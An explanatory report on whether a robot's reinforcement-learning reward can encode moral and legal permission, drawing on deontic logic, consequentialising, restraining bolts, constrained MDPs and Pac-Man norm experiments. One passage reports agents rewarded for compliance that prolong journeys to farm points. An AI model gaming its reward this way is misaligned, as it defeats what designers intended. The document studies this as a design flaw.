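# Can a robot's reward function represent moral and legal permission?

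## What a permission is and what a reward function does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives at every step. A permission is the status an act has under a set of rules when doing it breaks none of them. Robots that work among people have to respect permissions because they move through private rooms, handle other people's property and take orders from people who may not be entitled to give them. Engineers, logicians and philosophers have all worked on whether a robot's reward can represent the fact that an act is permitted, or whether that fact belongs elsewhere in the robot's design.

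Suppose a care robot carries medicine in a nursing home. It can take the corridor, which is worth 8, or a short cut through a resident's bedroom, which is worth 10. These values cover everything that makes a delivery good, such as speed and battery charge, but not whether the robot may enter the room. It may enter only if the resident consents or there is an emergency. Real rules are much like this. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Resident Bill of Rights* requires nursing home staff to knock and seek consent before entering a resident's room, "except in an emergency or where clearly inadvisable". The example is a little stricter and simpler than the law, which addresses human staff and tells them to seek consent, whereas the robot must have it.

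### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits, and it may be moral, legal or social. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, treats obligation and prohibition as two ways of putting one thing. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright explained why in *Norm and Action*, his Gifford Lectures at St Andrews of 1959–60. As von Wright's chapter *The Analysis of Norms* has it, what one ought to do is what one must not leave undone. An order to close the door is a prohibition on leaving it open, and a prohibition on entering the bedroom is an order to stay out of it. If O stands for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", then:

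- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds, that is, when not doing *p* is obligatory;
- *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds, that is, when not doing *p* is not obligatory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, substantially revised November 2026) traces these definitions back to medieval authors. The definitions accompany a division of all acts into three classes: obligatory, forbidden and optional. The permitted acts are the obligatory and optional ones, so an act can be permitted without being left to the agent's choice. If an emergency gave the robot a duty to take the fastest route, the short cut would be both obligatory and permitted. The division also requires that no act be both obligatory and forbidden, which real bodies of rules do not always guarantee.

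None of these terms describes what will happen. People break obligations and do forbidden things, and a robot that detects an open bedroom door can drive through it whether or not it is permitted to.

### Weak and strong permission

On the definition just given, a permission is merely the absence of a prohibition. Von Wright accepted that view in earlier work but came to think it a serious error, because nobody can list all possible acts. New ones arise as skills and institutions change, and there will always be many that a given lawgiver has never considered. Such acts are not forbidden, but nobody has decided to allow them either.

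He therefore separated two senses of permission. An act is permitted in the weak sense if no norm forbids it. A weakly permitted act is also permitted in the strong sense if it is "subject to norm", meaning that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it, or that the permission follows logically from other norms the authority has issued.

The law contains many weak and strong permissions. Before any statute dealt with the matter, a website that stored its visitors' search data had at most a weak permission to do so, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate a gap in a legal system. A strong permission is easiest to recognise as an exception to a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses an example from Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which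 forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence. The Act expressly permits licence holders to engage in them.

Moral permissions differ in the same way. No moral rule forbids whistling on an empty road, so none is needed to allow it. But a robot with a standing duty to do as its users ask needs a rule that permits it to refuse. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe giving their own robot such a rule, which allows it not to carry out an instruction that might lead to harm. This is a strong permission, and it has a point only because the robot otherwise has a duty to obey.

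An exception of this kind must remove the prohibition without creating an obligation. Governatori and colleagues show how easily a formal system gets this wrong. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and another covers lights with a "U-turn permitted" sign. If a programmer writes the second rule as an obligation that overrides the first, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. One remedy is a defeater, a rule that blocks the conclusion "U-turns are forbidden" without supporting any conclusion of its own. Similarly, consent in the nursing home removes the prohibition on entering the bedroom, but the robot may still take the corridor.

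Exceptions also depend on definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn there if it is safe. To apply both norms, a machine needs others that human drivers take for granted: that turning right counts as proceeding, and that moving within, say, a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The care robot would need definitions specifying that crossing a corner of the room counts as entering it, and which events count as an emergency.

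Von Wright observed that an authority can settle the status of acts that no norm covers by adding one general norm that permits whatever is not forbidden. The opposite norm, which forbids whatever is not permitted, leads to contradiction when the authority has permitted neither doing a thing nor leaving it undone, because both would then be forbidden. A narrower norm that forbids *doing* anything that lacks a permission is consistent, and it implies that leaving the thing undone is permitted. A robot's designer must choose between the two consistent defaults for situations that no rule covers.

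Strong permissions also differ in how much they include. The most limited is what von Wright calls a toleration, in which the authority declares that it will not interfere. A right adds a prohibition on others hindering the act, and a claim adds a command that others make the act possible. A resident who permits the short cut by consenting to it might only be tolerating the robot. If the staff must also keep out of the robot's way, its operator has something like a right. If they must open the door for it, the operator has something like a claim.

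Alf Ross, in *Directives and Norms* (1968), disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Governatori and colleagues distinguish strong from weak permission because some permissions make sense only if a prohibition exists, while others hold because none does. That seems a good enough reason to keep the distinction, however permission is finally analysed. Logicians also use "strong" and "weak" for a different contrast. In Shi's *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), a "strong" permission means that *every* action with a certain effect is permitted, and a "weak" one means that *some* action with that effect is permitted. This report uses both words in von Wright's sense.

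### Legal and moral permission

A permission always holds under some body of norms. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call these bodies normative domains and include law, morality and self-interest among them. The same act can be legally right and good for the person who does it, yet morally wrong. These verdicts don't contradict each other because each is based on different norms, and a legal code may lack a prohibition that morality contains. For example, few legal systems forbid breaking a promise to visit a dying friend. Similarly, if the law required only that a robot knock before entering a bedroom, the robot could knock and then lawfully cross the bedroom of a resident who had begged to be left alone, but the resident would still have a moral complaint.

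The researchers in The Conversation want robots to meet both standards, doing nothing illegal and nothing that is legal but undesirable. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also an unqualified "ought" that covers all domains at once. The care robot example does not depend on the answer, because we can assume for simplicity that law and morality both contain the bedroom rule.

### Reward, return and policy

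The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements:

- a set of states, such as the robot's position, its battery level and the time at which the medicine is due;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has taken an action in the present one;
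- a reward function, which returns a single number for each such step;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step the agent observes the state and acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives its reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, say this is best understood as a requirement that the state include every feature of the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if a resident's consent in the morning still matters in the afternoon, the afternoon's state must record it.

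The agent's aim is a high total over time, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. The total is called the return. In the notation of *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), it is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}$$

where $R_1$ is the first reward, $R_2$ the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return, so a prompt delivery beats the same delivery made late.

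A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name one action or give probabilities over several. Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can produce different returns on different days, and what counts is the average, or expected, return. An optimal policy π* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$$

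Ding notes that when the states and actions are finite, there is always at least one optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. The agent can look for such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The estimates eventually become correct if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. It can then act optimally by taking the action with the highest estimate.

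The figures 8 and 10 are expected returns of this kind, calculated from the point where the robot must choose its route. If nothing in the model concerns permission, the optimal policy is always to go through the bedroom.

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the idea behind reward functions, which they call the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is that goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They advise designers to use the signal to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Most of their examples are tasks, such as escaping from a maze or winning at chess, but they also suggest giving a robot a negative reward when it bumps into things or somebody yells at it.

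Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish evaluative concepts, such as good and bad, from deontic ones, such as right, forbidden and permitted. Evaluative concepts come in degrees, with a neutral point between good and bad, so one delivery can be better than another. Deontic concepts have no degrees, so an entry into the bedroom cannot be 70 per cent permitted. Reward comes in amounts, and on their account a single reward is evaluative. An action gets a deontic label such as "right" only indirectly, by being part of the policy that maximises the reward.

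### The objective and the permitted set

An optimisation problem has an objective and a set of options, which are easy to confuse. The objective is the quantity the agent maximises, here the expected return, and the options are what it chooses from. In an MDP, each state has a set of available actions, which are those the agent is able to take. The permitted set contains the available actions that remain open once the norms have been applied. Shi models permission in this way and requires that the permitted set never be empty, so that in every state the agent can do something without breaching a norm.

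The care robot at the bedroom door always has the same two available actions, the corridor and the short cut. Without consent or an emergency, the permitted set contains only the corridor, and the best permitted choice is worth 8. With either consent or an emergency, the set contains both routes, and the best permitted choice is worth 10. If a faster motor raised the value of the short cut from 10 to 12, the permitted set would not change. If the resident withdrew consent, the short cut would still be worth 10 as a delivery, but it would no longer be permitted.

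A designer can influence behaviour through the action set or the reward function, and one textbook example uses both. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* collects empty cans and runs on a battery. It can always search or wait, but it can recharge only when the battery is low. Recharging a high battery would be foolish, so the textbook leaves that option out of the action set. The robot can still run the battery flat, which brings a reward of −3. Both the omission and the penalty serve efficiency here and have nothing to do with norms.

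Designers face the same choice with norms, between removing forbidden actions and punishing them. Neufeld describes a "normative supervisor", a program that uses a theorem prover to work out which actions comply with a set of norms. The original version removes the non-compliant actions and lets the agent choose the best of the rest. The 2022 version leaves every action available and punishes the agent during training whenever it takes an action that the prover finds to be forbidden.

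There are three main proposals for where the bedroom rule belongs. The first puts it in the reward function, penalising entry without consent or an emergency heavily enough to make the corridor the better route. The second makes it a constraint on the optimisation, as in a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), where training looks for the highest return among policies that keep unpermitted entries within a set limit. The third uses a separate process to work out which actions are permitted, and the robot then optimises only over those.

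## The case for writing permission into the reward

The simplest way to keep the care robot out of the bedroom is to subtract a penalty from the delivery's reward if the robot enters without permission. A penalty of 3 lowers the value of the short cut through the bedroom from 10 to 7, below the corridor's 8, so the robot takes the corridor. If the resident consents, the penalty is lifted and the short cut is worth 10 again. The designer needs no separate component to check permissions, because the same maximisation that finds the fastest route also keeps the robot out of the room. Some moral philosophers have argued, though not about robots, that a ranking of outcomes can represent nearly every moral rule.

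### Rules rewritten as rankings

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. It seems to clash with ordinary moral rules, since most people think it wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it. To "consequentialise" a rule-based theory is to remove this clash by changing what makes an outcome good. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes an earlier version by the philosopher James Dreier, who counts a broken promise as a bad consequence if the theory forbids breaking promises.

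This works only if "outcome" is defined broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. On this view, the outcome of using the short cut includes both the medicine being on a bedside table at two minutes past nine and the fact that a robot crossed a woman's bedroom without her agreement to bring it.

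With outcomes this rich, a mechanical procedure can produce the ranking. In every situation, it places the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden acts. If the theory treats some permitted acts as morally better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order. The result matches the theory's verdicts by construction, provided that the "morally better" relation has the structure of a ranking. No ordinary ranking will fit if act A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

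Permission can also depend on who acts. Suppose Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A ranking that only counts broken promises would favour Abe breaking his, since one is better than two, but by common-sense morality he must not. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking, so that in Abe's ranking his own broken promise counts for more than other people's. A reward function can do this without modification. The care robot's penalty applies only to its own entries, so the robot gains nothing by entering one room to keep two other robots out of two other rooms.

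Time is harder to handle. The robot's return adds up its own penalties over time, so the robot would enter one bedroom uninvited today if that saved it from two such entries tomorrow. Some people would say that the rule forbids today's entry regardless. Capturing that verdict requires a ranking that changes with time as well as with the agent, which *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* allows but an ordinary return does not. Absolute prohibitions are also difficult to represent. That paper represents a ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies, and Dreier proposed a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. A learning algorithm needs a finite number, which leaves open whether a finite penalty still forbids an act or only requires a large enough benefit to justify it.

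Critics also object that the rewriting gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that a broken promise is bad only because breaking promises is wrong. This objection matters to philosophers who want consequentialism to explain why acts are right, but much less to those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pragmatic consequentialisers, who want a ranking because they can calculate with it. Seth Lazar, for instance, rewrites his own rule-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. A robot designer likewise needs the right verdicts, whatever explains them. But the procedure takes those verdicts as its input, so somebody has to know what is permitted before writing the ranking.

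### Choosing as if by preference

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen considered a person who first sets aside the options that her rules exclude and then takes the one she likes best from the rest. An observer can describe her as maximising an "as-if" preference, which ranks every excluded option below every allowed one and otherwise keeps her own ranking. Sen took this preference to be a description that fits her choices, not what she really wants.

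How well the description works depends on the rules. If they classify each option the same way whatever else is on offer, one as-if preference fits every choice in which at least one option is allowed. Other rules classify an option differently depending on the alternatives. Someone too polite to take the last apple will take an apple from a bowl of two but nothing from a bowl of one. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. The observer must either use a different ranking for each menu or describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of several count as different options.

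The robot's options can easily be described in enough detail to capture the rule against entering a bedroom without consent. Entering with consent and entering without it are different options, and a single ranking can place the first above taking the corridor and the second below it. A robot that picks the highest-ranked option will behave exactly like one that checks the rule and then picks the best permitted route.

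### Where the rewriting fails

Brown proved exactly which theories resist the rewriting, given a strict definition of consequentialism. On this definition, a theory is consequentialist if its permitted acts are always the top-ranked ones in exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds. Let $R_i(A)$ be the alternatives in the set $A$ that agent $i$ may choose. Brown shows that a theory fits the definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

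- agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$, so what is permitted does not depend on who is choosing;
- no moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty, so something is always permitted;
- dominance: if *x* is permitted and *y* forbidden in one situation, then *y* is forbidden in every situation where *x* is available.

A robot designer can ignore agent neutrality. Brown considers giving each agent a separate ranking and objects that, if one such set of rankings fits a theory, many others fit it equally well, so there is no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. That is a problem for a philosophical doctrine about the good, but a designer needs only one reward function that works for one robot. Philosophers also dispute the point. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a form of consequentialism that keeps agent neutrality and still includes rules such as Abe's.

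A robot may face a dilemma in which every available action breaches some norm, such as when it must either block a fire exit or enter a bedroom uninvited. A maximiser still finds a best option, and a test that equates "best" with "permitted" counts that option as permitted despite the breach. Some philosophers allow circular rankings, in which every option is worse than some other, but numerical rewards cannot represent them. Because the robot has to do something, choosing the least bad option may be all that anyone can ask of it. However, its operator needs a record of the penalties as well as the final choice to know that the robot breached a norm.

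### Permission to do less than the best

The main objection arises from dominance. If the resident consents, the robot may take either route, but a test that permits only the best option would forbid the corridor. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises a similar worry in a footnote, that an agent's designers may have to treat as prohibited every action that is suboptimal under the reward. Ordinary morality permits some suboptimal actions. For example, you may give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache when your own is severe, although keeping it would relieve more pain.

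One reply is to accept options that are good enough, which philosophers and economists call satisficing. Brown made up a version in which an option is permitted if it contains at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. This rule would permit both of the robot's delivery routes, because the corridor is worth 8 and the short cut is worth 10. But if a faster motor raised the short cut's value to 12, the threshold would rise to 9.6 and the corridor would become forbidden, although no norm had changed. In Brown's example, two options are worth 100 and 80. Both are permitted if a third option is worth 60, but if the third is worth 120, the option worth 80 is forbidden while the option worth 100 is still permitted. That violates dominance, so no single ranking can reproduce satisficing.

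Another reply uses two rankings. On Theodore Sider's "self-other utilitarianism", an act is permitted unless some alternative is better both for everyone overall and for everyone except the agent. Keeping the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for others, so both are permitted. But the theory does not let agents favour themselves. Suppose you need two painkillers because you have built up a tolerance, and two strangers in the same pain need one each. Giving the pills away is better on both rankings, yet most people think you may keep them. Portmore's "Schefflerian utilitarianism" allows this by counting the agent's well-being ten times in one of the rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the number ten seems arbitrary and the second ranking ad hoc. Brown shows that self-other utilitarianism breaks dominance too, so a designer who wanted its verdicts would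 need two numbers for each outcome and a rule for combining them.

A more natural pair of rankings for a robot is one for norms and one for the task. Suppose the norm reward is −1 when the robot breaches a norm and 0 otherwise. All compliant options then tie for best, so a robot maximising that reward may take any of them, and the task reward breaks the tie. Neufeld's 2022 system can work in roughly this way. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an agent that estimates expected violations and expected reward separately. It first narrows its actions to those with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward.

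This answers the objection by giving permission a reward function of its own, but a single number is no longer enough, and the design comes close to treating norms as constraints. The estimate of violations also includes future ones, so an innocent action scores below 0 if it makes a later breach likely. The estimate therefore measures the robot's expected compliance from now on, which is not quite the same as whether the present act is permitted.

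A defender of the single reward can instead deny that the robot needs to represent every permission. If the reward makes some permitted act best in each state, the robot never does anything forbidden, and the corridor's lower score makes no difference to its conduct. This seems right for a robot that works alone, but it is less satisfactory when a nurse asks whether the robot may take the corridor today, because a low score could mean that the route is forbidden or just that it is slow.

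### From a norm to a penalty

Engineers have built the single-reward version in some detail. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) borrows the name of a *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. In this design, an authority writes down in logic how the agent should behave, and the agent earns extra reward for conforming while it learns its own task. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a "normative restraining bolt", which instead describes violations and punishes the agent for them.

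**Write a formula for the violation.** The language is linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes sequences of events that come to an end. It has no formula for "it is obligatory that", because it describes what happens and not what ought to happen. It can, however, describe the events that would breach an obligation. With $\Diamond$ for "at some point", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the obligation to do α whenever β holds has the violation formula

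$$\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$$

A ban on entering the bedroom is represented by its violation, $\Diamond\,\textit{enter}$, which means that the robot enters at some point. A duty to deliver medicine by noon, once a nurse has ordered it, also needs the operator $\mathsf{U}$, for "until". Its violation is $\Diamond(\textit{ordered} \wedge (\neg\textit{delivered}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{noon}))$, which means that at some point a nurse has ordered the medicine and it then remains undelivered until noon.

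The formula can be turned into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states that moves from one to another as events occur. The automaton for the delivery duty needs a state for "no order outstanding", one for "order outstanding" and a final state for "deadline missed". An order moves it from the first state to the second, and it moves to the third at noon if the delivery hasn't been made. Neufeld and colleagues let their automata respond to the agent's actions as well as its surroundings, because many norms forbid an act regardless of its result.

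Adding the automata to the agent's state enlarges the state space from $S$ to $Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_N \times S$, where $Q_i$ is the state set of the $i$-th automaton. A robot in the corridor with an order outstanding is now in a different state from a robot in the same spot without one. The reward can therefore reflect the past while still depending only on the current state and action, as an MDP requires. A policy that is optimal in the enlarged model is also optimal for the original task with its history-dependent penalties.

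**Attach a penalty.** Whenever automaton *i* reaches its final state, the agent loses $r_i$:

$$R'(q,s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i\ \text{violated}} r_i$$

The agent then learns by ordinary Q-learning. After each violation, the automaton returns to its starting state or, if the norm requires something to hold continuously, to its state just before the violation. Without this reset, an agent that had broken a norm once would have no further reason to respect it.

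The approach has a precedent in deontic logic. In 1958, Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining an act as obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brings about a sanction. The restraining bolt uses a numerical penalty as the sanction.

### How a strong permission becomes a reward

A strong permission enters the bolt as an "exception specification", a further formula with a positive reward that exactly cancels the penalty. For the bedroom, the bolt would contain two pairs, with ∨ for "or":

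- $(\Diamond\,\textit{enter},\ -3)$
- $(\Diamond(\textit{enter} \wedge (\textit{consent} \vee \textit{emergency})),\ +3)$

If the robot enters with neither consent nor an emergency, only the penalty of 3 applies, and the short cut is worth 7. If it enters with consent, it also gains 3 in the same step, so the short cut is worth 10. The exception lifts the ban but gives the robot no reason to enter beyond the time saved, so the permission does not become an obligation.

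An exception has to cancel the penalty for entry exactly. Suppose the designer wrote consent and emergency as two separate exceptions, each worth 3. If the robot entered with consent during an emergency, it would gain 6 and lose 3, so it would be rewarded for entering the room, regardless of the delivery. Joining the two conditions with "or" in a single exception prevents this, but a designer with dozens of overlapping exceptions would have to check them all for such bonuses.

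The reward also doesn't distinguish strong permission from weak permission. An entry that the resident has expressly allowed is strongly permitted, while whistling in the corridor is weakly permitted because no norm mentions it. Both bring a net penalty of 0, so neither changes the reward. The distinction appears only in the list of formulas from which the designer built the reward. Neufeld and colleagues treat permissions solely as exceptions, so this is more a limit on what their method is meant to represent than a defect in it.

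### Why punishing violations works better than rewarding compliance

An agent that gains points for keeping a norm may behave differently from one that loses points for breaking it, because most norms are conditional and an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever its condition does not hold. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by the researchers for general readers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop at a crossing if pedestrians are present. A car rewarded for satisfying the rule would earn points at every moment without pedestrians, and might prolong its journey to collect more. The researchers call this procrastination, and in their experiments agents got stuck in cycles.

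They also show that choosing the reward carefully does not always prevent it. In a small example, a merchant must carry goods to market without cutting wood. It receives 50 points for extracting a resource, 100 for each one it sells and *r* for every step on which it complies with the ban. The discount factor is 0.9. The merchant prefers obeying the ban to cutting wood only if *r* exceeds 103.14. It prefers going to market to lingering among bandits, where it complies by doing nothing, only if *r* is below 59.99, so no value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

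If the merchant instead loses *r* for each violation, the conflict disappears. Lingering earns nothing, so the merchant goes to market without the wood whenever the penalty is above 103.14.

### The merchant experiments

The 2024 case studies use a larger version of this world. A merchant crosses a map from home to market, collecting wood and ore to sell. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, surrender its goods or try to escape, which always fails. Without norms, it learns to take the richest route and fight. Neufeld and colleagues trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms and chose the penalties by trial and error.

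The "pacifist" merchant would lose 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender its goods when attacked there. Logicians call the duty to surrender a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once an agent has broken another norm. The researchers arranged the map so that the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area. It surrendered its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area, giving up the resources beyond it. Another merchant, which would lose 50 points for arriving after sunset, took a shorter and less profitable route.

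The remaining case tests a strong permission. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but an exception returned them if the merchant was carrying none. The merchant cut wood once and obeyed the ban from then on. These results each come from a single learned route on a small map, so they show that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how reliably.

Setting a norm's penalty by trial and error is unreliable, because a penalty that is slightly too low has no effect. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces trial and error with a calculation. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several rewards. Each norm has its own reward, which counts violations, and the designer ranks the norms by priority. The agent should learn a policy that does as well as possible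 on the top norm, then as well as possible on the next without doing worse on the top one, and so on, with the task last.

An algorithm called convex hull value iteration first finds the policies that would be optimal under some set of penalties. A linear program then looks for the smallest penalties under which the target policy $\pi^*$ beats all the others:

$$\min\ r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi^*}(s) \ \ge\ \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon$$

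Here $\vec{V}$ lists a policy's expected violations, as negative numbers, followed by its expected task reward. The weights $\vec{w}$ are the penalties followed by 1, and ε is a small safety margin. When the care robot lacks consent, the corridor has no violations and a task reward of 8, while the short cut has one violation and a task reward of 10. The condition is then 8 ≥ 10 − *r* + ε, so the penalty *r* must be at least 2 + ε. With the faster motor, it would have to be at least 4 + ε, and the original penalty of 3 would be too small.

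Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy optimal under the calculated penalties respects the order of priority. They also prove that, where norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less. For the pacifist merchant, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, well below the hand-picked 5 and 120.

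In another case the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid danger. The only way out of the home area led through a dangerous one. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger penalty. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, which makes its size a poor guide to the norm's importance. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area to meet its deadline and avoided the second. When it had only the danger norm, it circled near home until time ran out.

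The 2025 system can also switch a norm on or off after training, because it learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm. In the test, the exception for a merchant without wood came into force only at step 15. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again. The drawback is that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states. On a small map, the calculation for the two norms about sunset and danger took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

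### Permission in Pac-Man

That calculation is too demanding for most real robots. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) therefore uses neural networks to learn the policy and a search to find the penalties. It also drops strict priority between norms, because strict priority can make an agent abandon its task to avoid a tiny risk. The paper tests this approach on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze with two wandering ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

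A "vegan" norm forbade eating ghosts. To set the penalty for breaking it, the researchers tried 100 values between 50 and 5,000, training five policies for each, and chose 1,637. They then trained 20 new policies and ran each for 10,000 games. They used two standard learning algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Without norms, DQN agents ate 3.7 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm they ate 0.009, or about one ghost every 110 games. Their average score fell from 1,490 to 869, mainly because they gave up the points for ghosts. Their win rate rose from 84% to 93%.

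The "vegetarian" norms added a strong permission to eat the blue ghost, so that only the orange one remained forbidden.

| Agent | Orange ghosts eaten per game (forbidden) | Blue ghosts eaten per game (permitted) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1,490 |
| PPO, no norms | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1,498 |
| DQN, vegetarian | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1,214 |
| PPO, vegetarian | 0.02 | 0.73 | 963 |
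| DQN, vegetarian, learning from images | 0.10 | 1.58 | 1,176 |

The DQN agents learned the exception almost perfectly. They ate slightly more blue ghosts than before and hardly any orange ones. The PPO agents obeyed the ban a little better but made much less use of the permission, eating 60% fewer blue ghosts than they had without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had more trouble using the information it received to tell the ghosts apart. An agent that cannot distinguish a permitted act from a forbidden one will tend to avoid both if the penalty is heavy. If we counted only violations, the PPO agents would seem to have learned the norm better, when they had in effect learned a stricter one.

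The permission also helped when two norms conflicted. A "hungry" norm required the player to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, which contradicts the vegan norm. Under both norms, DQN agents broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and won 18%. When the researchers added the permission, the agents could satisfy both norms by eating the blue ghost. They then broke the hungry norm in 17% of games, or in 8% with a different set of penalties, and won about 89%. PPO agents handled the contradiction better even before the permission was added. They broke the hungry norm in under 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, roughly the minimum the norm requires.

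The researchers compared their agents with two other methods, which plan with an explicit model of the game and its norms. On the vegan norm, agents with restraining bolts averaged 0.005 or 0.009 violations per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the other methods. The vegetarian results were closer. The better of the other methods averaged 0.03 violations and a score of 1,139. DQN scored higher but broke the norm more often, while PPO broke it less often but scored lower. The restraining bolts had a larger training budget, though each training step was faster and they needed no model of the game.

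Learning from images was less reliable. Frightened ghosts turn pale, which makes their colours hard to tell apart, and training failed altogether on the conflicting norms. Even in these tests, the agent received the states of its automata directly, so it did not have to work out from the picture whether it had broken a norm. The method assumes that each situation is reliably labelled with the facts on which the norms depend. The game program can report which ghost the player has eaten, but a care robot would have to judge whether a resident had consented. If it judged wrongly during training, it would be punished for permitted entries or go unpunished for forbidden ones.

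## The case for constraints inside the optimisation

A designer who penalises violations of a norm may have to raise the penalty whenever the robot gets faster or its task changes. Alternatively, the reward can cover only the task, with the norm as a constraint on how the robot does it.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home care robot that has to remind a person to take her medication, help her in and out of the shower and make a simple breakfast. It earns more reward for finishing sooner. But people expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot is allowed to let her linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that it is easy to write a reward for speed but very hard to write one that balances all of this.

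### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained MDP has several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to keep within limits. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* writes the problem as

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i,\mu) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

Here $V^\pi(r,\mu)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward function *r*, averaged over the starting situations μ. The task reward is $r_0$, the other reward functions represent norms, and each $\theta_i$ is a threshold. Engineers often count violations as costs instead, so the condition becomes an upper limit, $V^\pi_c \le \xi$. For the bedroom rule, the cost *c* would be 1 whenever the robot enters with neither consent nor an emergency, and 0 otherwise. Like a penalty, this cost doesn't distinguish strong from weak permission.

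The constrained version separates the question of which policies are acceptable from the question of which acceptable policy is best, while a single reward combines them. If the resident consents, both routes satisfy the limit, so the corridor is acceptable even though it has a lower value. A nurse who asks whether the robot may take the corridor can get a correct answer from the constraint alone.

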